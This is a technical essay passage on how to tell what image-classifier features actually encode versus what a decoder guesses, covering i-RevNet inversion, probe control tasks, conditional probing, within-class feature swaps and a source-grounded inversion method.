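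Choosing the best of several reconstructions is a problem only if the choice depends on the original picture. Takagi and Nishimoto compared their five candidates with the picture the person had seen, so information about that picture entered the result without going through the brain. Shirahama and colleagues also kept the best of many images, but they used only the features to choose it, picking the image whose features were closest to the target.

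## Tests that separate encoded content from the decoder's guesses

Suppose a decoder draws a person in a red hat, and the hat in the photograph was red. This match alone does not show that the features *contain* the colour, that the decoder can *extract* it, or that the classifier *uses* it, because red may be the most common colour for such hats. The features contain the colour if photographs of red and grey hats produce different features. A decoder can extract it if it turns this difference into the right colour on new photographs. The classifier uses it if removing the colour from the features would change its answer.

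### Containing, extracting and using a detail

Containing a detail is the weakest of the three. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an ImageNet classifier whose features contain the whole picture until the last step. Each block splits its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = S(b), b′ = a + F(b).

F is a small convolutional network. S only rearranges numbers, for example by moving neighbouring values into separate channels instead of pooling them. Running the block backwards means undoing S to get b, computing F(b) again and subtracting it from b′ to get a.

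Running the whole network backwards reproduced validation photographs with a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, close to the computer's rounding error, and random noise with an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. A decoder that relied on typical images would fail on noise, so this inverse needs no image prior.

i-RevNet misclassified 26.7% of validation pictures, compared with 24.7% for a standard ResNet of similar size. A version with seven times as many weights matched the ResNet. A good classifier therefore doesn't have to discard information before its final step, which averages over positions and computes the class scores. But ordinary classifiers may still do so. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) reports that ordinary ResNets were not invertible after training on CIFAR-10.

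A decoder may also fail to extract what the features contain. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how small changes to a typical photograph affect i-RevNet's final features. Of about 150,000 independent directions of change, 1,000 accounted for 80% of the total squared effect and 10,000 for 97%. Changes in most other directions barely alter the features, so a decoder trained on examples could easily miss them, although the exact inverse recovers them. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which contains as much information about its topic as the readable version but is much less useful without the key.

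Classification may require very little of the information in a network's features. Jacobsen and colleagues averaged i-RevNet's final features over positions. On 100 ImageNet classes, they could reduce these averages to about 200 numbers before simple classifiers lost much accuracy.

Testing whether a classifier uses the information in its features requires changing those features. Shu set the features of one image patch at a time to zero in a Vision Transformer. At a middle layer, zeroing patches ranked as important reduced the margin between the classifier's top two classes more than zeroing random patches did. At the last layer tested, zeroing had no effect because the classifier uses only a separate summary vector there. It therefore does not use anything a decoder recovers from that layer's patch features.

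### Re-encoding the picture

If a reconstruction's features are far from the target features, the decoder has drawn something that contradicts its input. A close match does not confirm every detail, since a red hat and a grey one match equally well if the features do not record colour. The noise-like images from unpenalized gradient search also match closely.

Checking only whether a reconstruction gets the same top class as the original image is a poor test of what the features encode. An image generated from the class name alone can pass, and about half of the BigGAN decoder's reconstructions failed.

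Editing the reconstruction makes the test more specific. If the reconstruction shows a red hat, one can paint the hat grey and pass both versions through the classifier. If the grey version's features match the target features about as well, the original match was no evidence for red. If they match clearly worse, the difference is evidence for red, unless the edit introduced some other flaw that the classifier reacts to.

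### Drawing several samples

Details that vary between samples did not come from the features. Agreement between samples is stronger evidence that the features encode a detail when that detail is less common. If 70% of a given type of hat are red and the features contain no colour information, ten independent samples would all show a red hat 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). If 95% are red, this would happen 60% of the time.

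Samples can also agree because the sampler has collapsed. Comparing them with the originals over many photographs can expose this. If the samples follow the true posterior, each original is statistically equivalent to another sample. Among photographs for which 90% of the samples show a red hat, about 90% of the originals should have one. A collapsed sampler that always produces a red hat might be right only 70% of the time.

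However, a sampler that ignores the features and draws red 70% of the time also passes this check, so the check detects false certainty but not a decoder too weak to extract the colour.

### What the class label alone can explain

A decoder can get many details right by inferring them from the class. Suppose 70% of the test objects in each class share one usual colour. A decoder that receives only the class label does best by always painting the usual colour, so it gets 70% right. If a decoder that receives the features gets 75% right, only the extra 5 percentage points are evidence that the features contain information about colour beyond the class.

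| Decoder's input | Usual colours right (of 700) | Unusual colours right (of 300) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class label only | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| The object's own features | 630 | 120 | 75% |
| Features of another object in the class | 567 | 57 | 62.4% |

In this example, the feature decoder gets 120 unusual colours right that the label-only decoder misses, but gets 70 usual ones wrong. The net gain of 50 objects is about 3.6 times its standard error of 14 (roughly the square root of 120 + 70). With only 100 objects and the same proportions, the gain would be 5 with a standard error of 4.4, and a gain that small could easily be due to chance.

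Comparing a feature decoder with a label-only decoder is fair only if both are equally powerful. A weak label-only decoder would make the features seem to encode more than they do. One solution is to train the same design on features shuffled within each class, so that each photograph is paired with the features of another photograph from its class. Those features reveal the class but nothing else about the picture. Shuffling across all classes removes the class information too, so the decoder can learn only what photographs look like in general.

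Zhang and colleagues turn their swap of brain scans into a measure that would also suit an image decoder. It leaves the trained decoder as it is and changes only its input:

Λ = average score with the right input − average score with another image's input.

If using another image from the same category causes a drop, the decoder uses information beyond the category. Zhang and colleagues require the same random seeds for both inputs and note that nobody has yet validated Λ on independent data.

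The last row of the table is a swap within the class. The feature decoder paints the unusual colour on 190 of the 1,000 objects (120 correctly and 70 wrongly). After the swap it still paints 190 objects that colour, but they are no more likely than the others to have it. The score falls by 12.6 points, much more than the 5 points gained over the label-only decoder, because the swapped features often cause the decoder to paint the unusual colour on the wrong objects. The drop therefore measures how much the decoder depends on its input, and overstates how much the input improves its answers.

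A swap should also move whole feature vectors. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel separately, which creates combinations of values that may not occur in any real scan. Such input can make a decoder's output odd for reasons unrelated to missing information.

### When subtraction misses information

Subtracting the label-only score can also understate what the features encode. Suppose every object is red or green, half of the classes are usually red and the other half usually green, and a feature records only whether an object's colour is unusual for its class. A decoder given only this feature gets 50% right, 20 points fewer than the label-only decoder, even though the label and the feature together determine the colour.

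Hewitt and colleagues solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B, here the label, and the other receives B and the features φ. For a detail Y, the gain is

I_V(φ → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ).

H_V is the lowest average of −log q that any probe in a chosen family V can achieve, where q is the probability the probe gives to the correct answer. The result therefore describes what probes in V can extract.

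The choice of method changed the conclusions about RoBERTa, a language model. The experiments measured how well a word's part of speech can be predicted from each layer, with a fixed vector for each word as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score suggested that this information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself fades, while the part that depends on context persists.

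Log probabilities can also reveal information that counting correct answers misses. Suppose the features indicate a 90% chance of red for half of the apples and a 50% chance for the others. Always guessing red is still as good as any other strategy, so accuracy stays at 70%. But the average loss falls from 0.61 to 0.51 nats because the features contain some information about the colour.

Neither calculation shows that the features encode colour itself. The features might instead encode an orchard in the background, from which the decoder predicts that the apple is green.

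### Control tasks for powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can learn by memorization. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the features of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

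| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the largest one can learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's features represent parts of speech in an accessible form. The probe could have memorized the real tags, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

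One could assign each ImageNet class a random colour, tint the training pictures accordingly, and train the decoder to reproduce the tint from the features of the untinted pictures. If the decoder succeeds on new photographs, it can store arbitrary links between classes and colours, and it could have learned the link between flamingos and pink in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they are unlike real language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control comes from the probe alone, because the features may themselves make words easy to identify, which helps with memorizing tags. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags,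 which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. It is more useful for flagging a powerful probe or decoder than for measuring what the features contain.

### Changing one property at a time

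Pairs of images that differ in only one property, such as the colour of an apple, can help separate encoded content from the decoder's guesses. If the output changes while the decoder and its noise stay fixed, the features contain the difference and the decoder can extract at least some of it.

The edit can still change more than intended. If someone changes the colour of an orange to yellow and the classifier labels it a lemon, the decoder may reconstruct it as yellow only because lemons are yellow. Experimenters should therefore check whether the predicted class has changed, or choose a colour that is not typical of any likely class.

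If editing an image does not change the decoder's output, one can compare the feature vectors of the original and edited images directly. Identical vectors prove that the classifier is invariant to that edit. If the vectors differ, the decoder may have missed the difference. They will almost always differ slightly, so the size of the difference is meaningful only in comparison with the effects of other edits.

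### Images unlike the training data

When a decoder correctly reproduces something its training images would not lead it to draw, such as a handwritten digit after training on ImageNet, that information must have come from the features.

When a decoder fails on unfamiliar images, the classifier may have discarded the content, the features may have unfamiliar values that the decoder handles badly, or the decoder's prior may have overridden the features. Training a new decoder on the unfamiliar images can help, as it did with street-scene maps. If the new decoder succeeds on held-out images, the old one contributed to the failure. But the new decoder has also learned what the unfamiliar images typically look like, so it needs its own label-only or shuffled control.

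Failures on ordinary photographs can mislead too, as FeatInv's poor results from pooled features did.

### Is a learned prior a help or a contamination?

Defenders of learned priors point out that any method that returns one picture needs some prior to choose among the preimages. A prior learned from photographs at least limits the search to pictures that resemble real ones, where the classifier's responses are more meaningful. Features from i-RevNet can be inverted without a prior only because the network discards no information before its last step.

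Critics object that the reconstructed image partly reflects the decoder's training data. Shu argues that a learned decoder's output depends on its architecture and training data as well as on the features.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generation as Reverse Encoding*, add that the decoder has to synthesize more as the features become more abstract. In one of their examples, RAE, an earlier system that decodes an encoder's final features, reconstructed a grey Christmas hat as red. They also trained an 89-million-weight decoder for each of two layers of DINOv3, a self-supervised network rather than a classifier. The PSNR was 30.25 from an early layer and 19.87 from the last block, so the squared error was about 11 times as large from the last block.

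The lower PSNR does not distinguish detail lost by the last block from detail the decoder failed to extract. Shi and colleagues' own system keeps the hat grey, but it reconstructs the photograph from the early layer, so the grey hat does not show that the deep features contain the colour. To generate new pictures, their system produces deep features, then early features, then pixels. It still invents colour and texture, but does much of this at an earlier stage.

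A strong prior does little harm when the same decoder is used to compare two inputs. It is much more of a problem when someone interprets a single reconstruction from a deep layer, where the features may determine little beyond the class and the decoder can fill in the rest convincingly from its prior.

### Shu's source-grounded inversion

Shu proposes to replace both the search and the trained decoder with a calculation that uses the original photograph. The photograph fixes the network's local derivatives, which describe how small changes at one layer affect the next. Let h be the target features, C their number of channels, and J the matrix of derivatives from the previous selected layer. In the simplest case, a chain of layers without branches, the method works as follows:

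1. Pass the photograph through the network and record the features and derivatives.
2. Carry the target backwards by computing Jᵀh / C, as backpropagation would. This gives a pattern of sensitivities, not yet an estimate of the earlier features.
3. Convert it into a first estimate, y₀ = G(Jᵀh / C), with a linear map G.
4. Carry y₀ forwards again, compare the result with h, and correct the estimate with a second linear map D: y = y₀ + D(Jᵀ(h − Jy₀)).
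5. Treat y as the new target and repeat until the calculation reaches the pixels.

Ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalizes large weights, fits G and D in advance on 4,096 photographs. The maps have no constant term, so features of zero give an image of zero.

On the same 16 photographs and ResNet18 layer, inversion with the fitted maps reached a pixel similarity to the original of 0.939, compared with 0.035 for Shu's gradient search. Each inversion took 0.14 seconds instead of 24, not counting the time to fit the maps.

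The comparison is uneven because the search had no access to the photograph after computing the target. Shu's swap test shows how much this matters. When the features came from photograph A and the derivatives from photograph B, the ResNet18 output had a similarity of 0.939 to B and only 0.034 to A. The derivatives depend on which features are positive and which positions max-pooling selects, so they can contain detailed information about B even when the target features do not.

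Shu treats this as part of the method, which aims to show what a feature picks out in a given photograph, not to reconstruct the photograph from the features alone. Different channels give different pictures, and zero features give zero output, which rules out a fixed template. Neither control shows that a detail in the output came from the target features.

The method also depends on its training data, since G and D are fitted on photographs. For a Vision Transformer, the pixel similarity rose from 0.129 with 512 training photographs to 0.702 with 4,096.

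It is therefore poorly suited to testing whether a layer encodes the colour of a hat. The test would require changing the target features while keeping the source photograph fixed, and on ResNet18 the resulting picture would probably still show the hat from the photograph.
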